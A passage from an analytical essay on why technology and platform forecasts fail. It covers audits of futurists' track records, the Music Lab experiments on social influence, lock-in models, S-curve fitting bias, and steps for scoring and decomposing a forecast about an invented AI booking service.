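| Extending a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% |
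| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concludes that trends beat expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the 16% may reflect that report more than experts in general. One of its odd forecasts was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

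The study also found that accuracy did not decline as forecasts looked further ahead. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. This seems to contradict the 2012 study, but the scoring rule favors distant forecasts. A ten-year forecast counts as correct if the event falls within a six-year window, while a thirty-year forecast is allowed an 18-year window.

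The claim that every method beat a random guess is even weaker. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, then tested whether any method was clearly worse than that. The expert forecasts scored 17%, which was too close to 21% to prove that they were worse but doesn't show that they were better. Muehlhauser, whose employer paid for the study, did not find the random-guess comparison convincing either.

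Mullins also reports that long-term forecasts were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early, but this comparison includes only events that eventually happened. Of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, 236 had come true at some point and 187 had not. An event that still hasn't happened can't have happened earlier than forecast, so adding those 187 would tilt the errors heavily towards expecting too much too soon. The exceptions are a few that predicted something would stay the same.

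Another 326 forecasts were specific enough to check, but the team lacked the time or the evidence to settle them. The true success rate would be 20% if all of them failed and 63% if all of them came true. Neither extreme is likely, but an audit's result can depend heavily on which records survive.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, reached a more favorable result when they scored forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They judged the forecasts' overall accuracy to be high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about weapons' physical effects, which agrees with Albright's finding about computing.

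### How graders reach different verdicts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. His business partner Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions in the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, judging them as Kurzweil wrote them, and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%.

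Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he didn't pick people for their failures. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% for accuracy and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague or too far in the future to score.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, judged a different group of forecasters much more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their science fiction, so their reputations didn't depend on having forecast well. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and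 Heinlein 32%.

Those percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Luu objects that near misses should count as wrong. If both groups are counted as wrong, the scores fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. This is harsher than Luu proposes, since he would still leave out the truly ambiguous cases, but the scores remain far above those he gave Kurzweil and Kaku.

More of the difference probably comes from what each grader accepts as a prediction. Arb marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would have refused to score because they can't be wrong. Most of the predictions Arb graded also had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the author's average time horizon. Kurzweil often named a year, so his predictions could also be wrong about timing.

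Luu graded nine predictions about computing that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Taken as written, they scored 4.5 out of 9, or 50%. With credit for getting the direction right, they scored between 7 and 8, or 78% to 89%. The grader and the predictions were the same both times, so the difference comes from the grading rule alone.

The same ratings can give different results depending on how they are combined. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Counting every rating equally gives 12% true and 52% false, and Karnofsky used the second figure. Luu objected that the volunteers had skipped predictions as they pleased, so the totals don't represent the share of predictions that came true. He instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, which pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale.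 Only 3 of the 105 predictions then rounded to "true" and 32, or 30%, to "false", so both shares were lower than in the first count.

Judges also disagree about individual predictions. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, but a commenter on Karnofsky's essay disputed the grade. A person first orbited the Earth in 1961, so the commenter has a good case unless Heinlein meant routine travel. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade predictions from an article by Asimov, and its scores matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions both had graded.

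A hit rate is also hard to interpret without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. When Luu wrote, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, largely by betting against people who had made wild claims. Arb rated the difficulty of the predictions it assessed, and on the hard ones Heinlein got 1 of 17 right, while Asimov got 10 of 21. Much of Heinlein's 32% came from safe predictions, such as one that nobody would travel through time.

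The better scoring rule depends on what the reader needs. Karnofsky's reading, which gives forecasts credit for getting the direction right, suits somebody who wants to know whether futurists notice important developments. Luu's strict scores are a better guide for somebody deciding whether to build a business on a platform by 2030, because that decision requires the number and the date to be right.

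### Few audits separate technology from adoption

Most of these audits can't show directly whether adoption claims fail more often than technology claims. Kahn and Wiener's list includes both human hibernation, which scientists would have to make possible, and widespread business use of computers, which firms would have to pay for. Albright sorted the list by field rather than by type of claim. Mullins recognized the problem, and her study counts a forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010 as correct but a forecast that they will be commonplace by then as wrong. However, she doesn't give separate success rates for the two types.

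Arb's audit comes closest, because it separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky reports results for the first group and for all predictions together, so subtracting the first group from the total gives the results for the second. The table again leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses.

| | What technology could do | Its interaction with the economy or culture |
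|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 right (51%) | 61 of 173 right (35%) |

All three writers did better on the technology. In Wise's much older sample, Americans also predicted new technology significantly more accurately than its effects. Neither culture nor effects is quite the same as adoption, because a prediction about culture may concern how people will live with a machine that everybody already owns. Still, the results are consistent with Meta's experience with headsets. The 2015 World Economic Forum panel had the order backwards, since it was slightly more confident about mass use than about first examples.

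*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) scored adoption alone, using sales of the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked also had sales above $10 billion, and three of those were above $100 billion. Funk argues that the magazine focused too much on advances in science and too little on other ways technologies improve.

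His test is useful because it also counts what the forecasters missed, which a simple hit rate ignores. But he had to choose the $10 billion threshold himself, because calling something a breakthrough doesn't predict a particular level of sales. A medical technique could save many lives without reaching $10 billion in sales.

### Rodney Brooks grades himself

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published *My Dated Predictions*, about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. He promised to review the predictions every New Year's Day until 2050. Most of them give a year by which something will happen or a year before which it won't, and the rest are marked "not in my lifetime".

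Brooks often made separate predictions about when a technology would be available and how widely it would be adopted. He predicted that any American with enough money would be able to buy a flying car no earlier than 2036, that flying cars would make up 0.01% of US cars no earlier than 2042, and that they would not reach 0.1% in his lifetime. His yearly scorecards, the latest from January 2026, include the original wording beside his comments, so readers can check his grades. He thinks his predictions have aged well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

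Some of his grades are generous. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as a success. But these models are a form of deep learning, so they hardly count as something beyond it.

Brooks's prediction for driverless taxis has the opposite problem. He did not expect a service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even within a limited part of a major US city, before 2032. Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco by 2024, so he appears to have missed by about eight years. Brooks has argued that such cars are less independent than they appear, because remote staff help them when they get stuck. That is a fair point about the technology, but a passenger who sees an empty driver's seat would probably call the taxi driverless. Because the verdict depends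 on what counts as driverless, someone other than the forecaster should make it.

The form of Brooks's predictions also makes them more likely to hold. A prediction of "no earlier than 2036" is wrong only if the thing happens before then, so it stays true even if the thing never happens. A sceptic who attached a distant year to every item would have an almost perfect record for a decade. For a few items, Brooks also gave a latest date, which is a much harder test.

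### How many platforms survive

Survival studies examine what became of platforms instead of what people said about them, which avoids disputes about wording. In *A Study of More Than 250 Platforms Reveals Why Most Fail* (2019), David Yoffie, Annabelle Gawer and Michael Cusumano compared 43 successful platforms with 209 that failed. The failed platforms lasted 4.9 years on average.

The share of successes, 43 of 252 platforms or 17%, is not a new platform's chance of success, because Yoffie and colleagues started with large, publicly traded winners and then looked for as many failed American competitors as they could find. The percentage therefore depends on how hard they searched. Successes would have made up 30% of the total if they had stopped at 100 failures, and 4% if they had found 1,000. They also left out small platforms that survived without becoming large companies, and markets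 in which every platform failed.

To get a base rate, someone would have to list every platform launched in a given year, before knowing the results, and follow them all. The average life of 4.9 years has a similar limitation. It covers only platforms that died, so the owner of a four-year-old platform can't use it to estimate how long the platform has left. MySpace was about five years old when it reached its peak.

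The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consultancy, found that fewer than 15% of business ecosystems were sustainable in the long run. It defines an ecosystem as a group of largely independent firms that together deliver a product or service, usually around a digital platform. It also studied more than 100 failures in detail, which on average had lasted 6.8 years and raised $185 million. Failure meant that an ecosystem dissolved, shrank to an insignificant market share, or sold for much less than its initial funding.

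The Institute uses the 15% to estimate how much money investors lose. It assumes that 60% of the $100 billion a year going into venture capital funds ends up in platforms and ecosystems, and that 85% of these fail:

$$\$100 \text{ billion} \times 0.60 \times 0.85 = \$51 \text{ billion a year}$$

This treats the share of ecosystems that fail as if it were the share of invested money that is lost. Investors may put more money into the ecosystems that last, and they can recover some of their money when another company buys a failed one cheaply.

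Surviving is also much easier than meeting a typical forecast. Roblox has survived, but it has only a small fraction of the users that Gartner's 2022 forecast required. Even an accurate survival rate would therefore overestimate how often predictions of enormous growth come true.

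## Why the predictions failed, compared across the cases

Audits can count failed forecasts, but explaining why they failed requires examining them individually. The table compares seven forecasts about Facebook, virtual worlds, crypto, AI's abilities and AI's use.

| Case | Who predicted | Claim | Error | What they misjudged | Proxy or definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Cannarella and Spechler, 2014 | It will lose 80% of its peak users by 2017 | Far too low | Adoption | Google searches, in place of users |
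| Virtual worlds | Gartner, 2022 | A quarter of people will spend an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026 | Too high, at least sevenfold | Adoption | "Metaverse", an elastic term |
| Crypto | Mark Williams, 2013 | A bitcoin will cost under $10 by mid-2014 | Too low, 64-fold | Value | Market price |
| Crypto | World Economic Forum panel, 2015 | Blockchains will store 10% of world GDP by 2025 | Too high, fourfold | Adoption | Value of all coins |
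| AI's abilities | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | The best MATH score will be 12.7% in June 2022 | Too low, fourfold | Technology | Score on one benchmark |
| AI's use | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Hospitals can stop training radiologists | Expected too much | Adoption | Reading images, in place of the whole job |
| AI's use | OpenAI staff, 2022 | At most 100,000 people will use ChatGPT in its first week | Too low, at least tenfold | Adoption | Sign-ups |

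Four of the seven forecasters expected too little and three expected too much, so hype can't explain all the errors. These forecasts are well known partly because they missed, so the count doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

### Users copy each other

People often join a platform because others have joined, so a small early lead can grow into a large one. A forecaster could therefore understand the product and its users perfectly and still fail to predict the result. This is hard to test in real markets because nobody can rerun one to see whether the result would change.

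Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, found a way to run the same history several times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website for teenagers.

The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. People in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in the other eight groups, called worlds, also saw how many times each song had been downloaded by earlier visitors, but only those in their own world. Every song started with zero downloads. Downloads in the independent group therefore measured a song's quality, meaning how much these listeners liked it when they had nobody to copy. Differences between the eight worlds measured how much luck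 and copying could change a song's popularity.

*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes two runs of the experiment, each with about 7,000 people. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. With the grid, a visitor had about a 20% chance of trying the most popular song and a 7% chance of trying an average one. With the ranked column, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

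Copying made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. The coefficient was about 0.25 in the first independent group and 0.2 in the second. In the eight worlds, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 with the ranked column.

Copying also made success harder to predict. An average song had 2.1% of a world's downloads. In the ranked version, a song's share differed by about 1.3 percentage points between worlds, compared with 0.4 points between two random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They concluded that experts fail to pick hits because what people like doesn't fully determine the outcome,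 and that no amount of skill or market research can make it fully predictable.

Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 new participants, who were older, more often male and from more countries. Success was again more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts. It seems to have been easier to predict than with the teenagers, perhaps because the new participants each tried twice as many songs, so fewer good songs went unheard.

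#### What copying changes

A reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, separated each listener's choice to try a song from the choice to download it. Download counts strongly affected which songs people tried, but once people had heard a song, its popularity made no difference to whether they downloaded it.

That distinction matters for platforms because publicity or a bonus can attract visitors who don't stay, as happened with Second Life and El Salvador's payment app, Chivo.

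Another reanalysis, *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), suggests that many leads in popularity that arise by chance correct themselves. Van de Rijt points out that an inferior option keeps its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. Suppose 15% of people would naturally prefer it, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. If the next group is equally large and its choices fall halfway between its own taste and the option's current share, 55% will choose the inferior option. Its overall share is then 75%, so 45% of the following group will choose it, and the lead keeps shrinking.

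Van de Rijt found that in 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, downloads matched quality more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. When songs appeared in a grid, the average rank correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 that independent choices would have produced. When they appeared in a ranked column, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choices. The correction was therefore less complete where people could see popularity most clearly. Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with seven choices, each between two pictures, pieces of music or texts, and gave the less preferred option a false lead. The preferred option eventually won in all seven.

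Krumme and colleagues found less reassuring long-run results when they simulated the ranked version for 100,000 listens, about 40 times as many as in a real Music Lab world. Differences between worlds shrank by only about a third, but almost disappeared without copying. The two results are compatible if good songs reliably rise but their exact shares still depend on luck. In that case, it could be safe to predict that a platform will be popular but not that it will reach a billion users.

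Music Lab is also a poor model of how a platform's value depends on how many people use it. A song sounds the same however many people have downloaded it, but a social network is useless without other users. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes cases where being unpopular makes an option less valuable, which rules out most platforms. Real markets also have advertising, recommendations from friends, and people who return every day, while Music Lab participants could take part only once.

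#### Arthur's model of two technologies

The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models the case that Music Lab leaves out. Two technologies, A and B, both improve as more people adopt them. People arrive one at a time and choose whichever currently gives them the higher payoff. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who naturally prefer B.

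For a worked example, let people value the technology they naturally prefer at 10 and the other at 7.5, and let each earlier adopter of a technology add 1 to its value. One possible sequence of arrivals is:

| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
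| 4 | R | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | S | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | R | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | S | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

The eighth person would have preferred B but chooses A because more people have it. Everyone who comes later will choose A too, since A's lead can now only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, calls this a point of no return, which in the example comes when either technology leads by three.

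If each arrival is equally likely to be of either type, A's lead moves up or down by one like a series of coin tosses until it reaches 3 or −3. When A leads by $x$, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{x + 3}{6}$$

so A starts with a 50% chance, which rises to 67% if the first person happens to be of type R. On average, nine arrivals settle the contest. An observer who knew every payoff could therefore predict with confidence that one technology would take the whole market, but could do no better than a coin toss at naming it.

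*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) illustrates an earlier version of the model with cars arriving on an island that has no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers soon all keep to the same side, but a dog running into the road may determine which side that is. Arthur also showed that this result depends on adoption making a technology more attractive. If crowding makes it less attractive, the two technologies share the market in predictable proportions.

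In the model, adopters never switch technologies, and companies can't cut prices to win them over. These assumptions may fit a factory that has bought a machine, but they don't fit MySpace, whose users could open a Facebook account for free and keep both for a while.

#### Which forecasts copying explains

Copying explains contests between similar platforms better than it explains most of the forecasts in the table. It helps explain why Renren collapsed and Weibo grew after the same method had predicted that both would decline. It may also help explain why bitcoin survived when thousands of other coins disappeared, since a coin is worth holding only if other people will want it later.

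Cannarella and Spechler's irSIR model included people copying each other, both in joining and in leaving. Their forecast failed because nobody who left could return in the model. Gartner's forecasts covered virtual worlds in general, so they didn't depend on which world won. The MATH forecasts were not about users. ChatGPT's first million users probably heard about it from each other, although we can't confirm this from OpenAI's sign-up count.

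Copying also doesn't explain why forecasts would miss in one particular direction. It widens the range of possible results, so an unbiased forecaster should sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. But two forecasts about virtual worlds, made 15 years apart, were both far too high, which suggests some other cause.

### Early data do not fix the ceiling

A forecaster with good data on a platform's first years still has to guess how large it can become. Take a logistic curve with a starting value of 1, a growth rate of 1 and a ceiling of $K$:

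$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)e^{-t}}$$

At time 2, a platform with a ceiling of 100 has reached 6.9, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 7.3, so a tenfold difference in the ceiling produces a 6% difference in the data. By time 5 the values are 60 and 129, and by time 10 they are 99.6 and 957. An observer can clearly tell the two platforms apart from the data only after the smaller one has visibly slowed.

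With perfect measurements, 6% would be enough to tell the curves apart. Wagenvoort (2026) tested the effect of measurement error in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. He generated artificial adoption data from logistic curves with known ceilings, added random errors of around 10% to the early values, and fitted new curves to the results. He repeated this 10,000 times for each stage of growth.

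When the data covered only the first 5% of the rise, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true one, and half of all estimates fell between 20% and 55%. The fits also put the moment of fastest growth about three years too early. The fits became reliable only once the data covered 30% to 40% of the rise. Estimates of the growth rate, however, were roughly right from the start, because the steepness of the early curve shows it directly.

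The fitting method matters too. Wagenvoort's main method matched the way he had generated the errors. When he switched to the more common non-linear least squares, which assumed the wrong kind of error, the median estimate improved to about 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ran from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times as much. An analyst who averaged many such forecasts would have greatly overestimated the ceiling, because a few enormous estimates dominate an average.

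Wagenvoort connects the low estimates to Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Part of the long-run underestimate could come from a statistical error rather than a lack of imagination.

#### Correcting the bias

In his correction, the analyst fits a curve to the early data, which reveal the growth rate and the size of the errors, and then generates thousands of artificial data sets with the same features and a known ceiling. Fitting curves to these shows how much the method usually underestimates the ceiling at that stage. If its estimates are typically 40% of the true ceiling, the analyst divides the original estimate by 0.4, so a fitted ceiling of 40 million users becomes 100 million.

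The correction works in simulations, but it depends on the errors behaving as the analyst assumes. It can fail when data points are few and errors are large, as they usually are in a platform's first year. It also assumes that the platform is on an S-curve. If the platform instead rises and then collapses, raising the estimated ceiling makes the forecast worse.

In another part of the thesis, Wagenvoort and colleagues used 120 historical adoption paths to produce ranges instead of single numbers. The ranges were well calibrated when the team tested them on past data, but they were very wide. The 90% range for the world's solar power in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference, with a median of about 80. Even ranges this wide may be too narrow for platforms. The researchers kept only technologies with a complete S-curve and removed data from periods of decline,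 so their data include few products like Second Life.

#### Forecasts with and without a curve

Of the seven forecasts, only the Facebook one came from fitting a curve to early data. It had a similar weakness, because the search data barely constrained a crucial starting value.

Gartner, which published no method, predicted far too many users, whereas fits to early growth tend to put the ceiling too low. Anyone who projects rapid growth without considering a ceiling will eventually overestimate the number of users.

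Scores on the MATH benchmark can't exceed 100%, but the Hypermind forecasters didn't know when scores would rise. The World Economic Forum's panel and OpenAI's staff gave opinions without fitting a curve to data.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect what it predicts. If people believe a platform will be popular, they may join it and make the forecast true.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this on another 12,207 people in an artificial music market. They let download counts build up without interference, then secretly inverted the ranking in some of the worlds. They swapped the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. From then on, the counts grew from real downloads.

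For most songs, the false ranking became a self-fulfilling prophecy, as false popularity turned into real popularity over time. But the very best songs recovered, so the market as a whole didn't come to match the false ranking. People also downloaded fewer songs in total, presumably because the ranking steered them towards songs they didn't like.

van de Rijt looked at the same data and emphasised the recovery. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap had promoted the song of lower quality, and in all of those pairs its advantage shrank as the experiment went on. By the second half of the period after the swap, the song that had been first was already beating the one that had been last, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in another. The original researchers were right that the false ranking changed what people did. Whether it would have lasted is less clear, because the experiment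 ended while the songs were still recovering.

Outside the laboratory, companies spend heavily to make their own predictions come true, and often fail. Promotion can persuade people to try something but can't make them like it. Salganik and Watts give the example of Carly Hennessy, a singer whose first album cost MCA Records $2.2 million to produce and promote and sold 378 copies in its first three months. They also cite an estimate that major labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign.

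Meta spent far more on the metaverse and still attracted few users. The forecast had publicity, money and a famous founder behind it, so its failure suggests that these are not enough to make a prediction come true.

Self-fulfilling forecasts come true, but a forecast can also cause its own failure by provoking people into preventing what it predicts. Libra is the clearest example, because central bankers objected to the scale that Facebook had promised. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have had a similar effect, because with fewer trainees, hospitals would have competed harder for the radiologists they had. Some people did choose other careers, but probably too few to change the result.

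The other forecasts seem to have had little effect on their subjects. There is no sign that people left Facebook because two Princeton students expected them to, or that Google's researchers worked more slowly because forecasters on Hypermind expected little. Forecasts of a coin's price can affect it more directly, since people can buy or sell in response, but Williams's forecast of $10 and Tim Draper's of $250,000 both failed.

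### Errors of judgement

#### Taking a demonstration for demand

A successful demonstration shows that a product works and often that people will try it, but it is much weaker evidence that they will keep using it. Even in Music Lab, where the songs were free and a download took one click, most listening did not lead to a download. The teenagers in the ranked version downloaded 40% of the songs they tried, while the older group that Salganik and Watts recruited downloaded only 17%, for the same songs on the same website. The difference between trial and demand depends on who is trying the product, so a forecaster can't correct for it with a fixed discount.

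The forecasters whose predictions were too high seem to have inferred how people would use a technology from what it could do. By 2007, people could work, shop and meet as avatars in Second Life, and Gartner expected most internet users to do so. Hinton and the World Economic Forum's panel reasoned similarly, as AT&T had with the Picturephone.

An exciting demonstration can lead people to overestimate demand, but OpenAI's staff underestimated it. They may have expected the public to be only as interested as developers had been in similar models. When a product is awkward to use, modest interest in it can hide greater demand.

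#### Reasoning from one precedent

The forecast for Facebook relied on a single earlier network, MySpace. Seven years earlier, commentators had used MySpace's growth to argue that nobody would displace it. Neither the forecasters nor the commentators had enough cases to know which features of MySpace's history would repeat.

Music Lab gives some idea of how well one precedent predicts another outcome. Dante's song "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight ranked worlds of teenagers. Among the older participants, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. A record company that had tested it only on teenagers would probably have dropped it.

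Across all 48 songs, the correlation between average ranks in the two groups was 0.52. Between the grid and ranked versions, whose participants were similar, it was 0.93. Squaring these correlations shows that one set of ranks accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other in the first comparison and 86% in the second. A precedent is therefore much more useful when it involves the same kind of people, even if the product looks different. These figures also overstate how useful precedents are, because they average over several worlds, while a forecaster looking at MySpace sees only one.

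By this standard, MySpace was a reasonable comparison in some ways, because many Americans used both networks. But Facebook was already much larger and more international, and many of its users had never belonged to a social network that failed.

#### Hindsight

After a product succeeds, people find reasons why its success was inevitable. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, and Salganik and Watts imagine a fan explaining that the book had what readers wanted and the publishers missed it. This explanation is hard to refute because nobody can release the book again to see whether it fails.

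In Music Lab, researchers could check explanations of a song's success by comparing how the same songs did in separate worlds. One song was the most popular in seven of the eight ranked worlds, but in the eighth, people downloaded it less often than a song that did nothing special elsewhere. Someone who saw only the eighth world could have written a convincing article on why that other song deserved to win. Salganik and colleagues expect such explanations to be more tempting when people copy each other, because copying makes people appear to agree about what is good.

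Hindsight affects the lessons people draw from failed predictions, and so their next forecasts, though it can't have caused the original errors. By 2014 MySpace's decline looked inevitable, which made a model in which every network must decline seem more natural than it was. Hindsight also makes old forecasters look more foolish. Williams's $10 forecast for bitcoin looks absurd now that the price has passed $100,000, but thousands of other coins did become worthless.

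People also remember the surprises unevenly. Salganik and Watts note that expected hits that fail are harder to document than rejected products that succeed, because few people write about the failures. An executive who has heard many stories like Harry Potter's and few like Carly Hennessy's will tend to think that experts are too cautious.

### Why the errors pointed in different directions

Forecasters often underestimated what AI would be able to do, overestimated virtual worlds, and misjudged crypto in both directions. Much of the difference comes from who had to act before each prediction could come true.

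A research team can raise a benchmark score without the public or institutions changing what they do, as Google did when it broke the MATH record. Forecasters who had seen small improvements expected progress to stay slow. The claim that people underestimate AI fits tests with clear answers best. It is too broad as a general rule because forecasts of autonomous AI research have tended to be too early.

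For Gartner's 2022 forecast to come true, about two billion people would have had to spend an hour a day in virtual worlds, taking that time from television, sleep, work or other parts of the internet. Better headsets made virtual worlds more pleasant but didn't give people more free time. ChatGPT took much less time to use, since a person could use it for two minutes in the middle of something they were already doing and still count as a weekly user.

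Crypto's skeptics and enthusiasts each drew a wrong conclusion from a correct observation. Mike Hearn saw that Bitcoin could not handle the world's payments, and concluded that its price would fall. Enthusiasts saw that some people badly wanted to own bitcoins, and concluded that banks and governments would move their records onto blockchains. Bitcoin's price needed only enough buyers with money in order to rise, and it found them. But it never became a common way to pay, which would have required shops, customers and regulators to accept it together.

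## How to weigh a forecast about a new platform

People often have to act on a confident forecast about a new platform years before anyone can check it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) notes that no technology forecasting method is generally accepted as best, because the choice depends on the data and experts available and on what the forecast is for. Studies support some of the five steps below much better than others.

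Parley, an invented platform used here as an example, is an AI service that makes appointments. A customer's AI agent negotiates a time with the agent of a hairdresser, dentist or garage, so Parley is useful only if enough businesses have joined. In December 2026, its founder announces that within three years nobody will phone to make an appointment. A firm that sells booking software to hair salons has to decide whether to rebuild its product around Parley.

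### Step one: rewrite the claim so that someone can score it

Muehlhauser compares old forecasts that a reader can judge with ones that are too vague. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. A reader can't judge a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because it doesn't include a standard for how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.

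The founder's claim is like the one about the weather, because somebody will always phone a hairdresser. The booking firm could rewrite it as: *in at least one calendar month before the end of 2029, at least 20 million different people will each keep an appointment they made through Parley, according to the company's published figures.* Suppose Parley also needs roughly that many people to cover its costs.

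Published figures can disappear or change. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast about the number of Americans aged 14 and over. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The firm should therefore name a second source now, or a person who will decide if no good source exists.

People can disagree about whether a forecast came true even when its terms were carefully defined. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with a verifiable test explosion as evidence. India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so a critic could argue that it already counted as one in 1988. Tetlock and colleagues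 rescored the five-year forecasts on that basis and got the same average scores to two decimal places. Scoring a forecast under both definitions is an easy way to check whether a disagreement about wording affects the result.

They also suggest that opposing camps negotiate the terms of a bet in advance. If Parley's founder rejects the rewritten claim as too strict, the firm learns that the promise in the announcement was weaker than it seemed.

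### Step two: split the claim into conditional parts

The rewritten claim has three parts, and each probability assumes that the earlier parts have come true. The firm's first guesses are:

- 0.9 that Parley's agents make bookings reliably at a price people will pay;
- 0.3 that, if they do, Parley ever reaches 20 million monthly users;
- 0.4 that, if it ever does, it does so by the end of 2029.

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.108$$

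The whole claim therefore has a probability of about 11%. Splitting the claim into parts also shows where more research would help. If a demonstration convinced the firm that the technology was certain to work, the overall probability would rise only to 12%. If the firm learned that the chance of reaching 20 million users was 0.6 instead of 0.3, the overall probability would double.

Long chains of probabilities can mislead, because almost anything looks unlikely after enough multiplication. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method had a weakness that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who survives two stages is probably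 stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later probabilities should rise. If surviving the first two stages had raised the other four to 80%, Trump's chance would have been

$$0.5^2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.10$$

or five times as high. The same applies to Parley. If it ever reaches 20 million users, people must have liked it more than the firm now expects, and a well-liked service tends to grow quickly. The 0.4 has to describe that world and not the present one.

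Small errors in the guesses also compound when they are multiplied together. If all three guesses are 10 percentage points too high, the true figure is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 5%. If all three are 10 points too low, it is 20%. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result, such as a phone maker installing Parley on every new phone. It is safer to use only a few parts and to estimate the whole claim directly as a check.

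People find the date especially hard to judge. If an event has the same probability $f$ in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over $T$ periods is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

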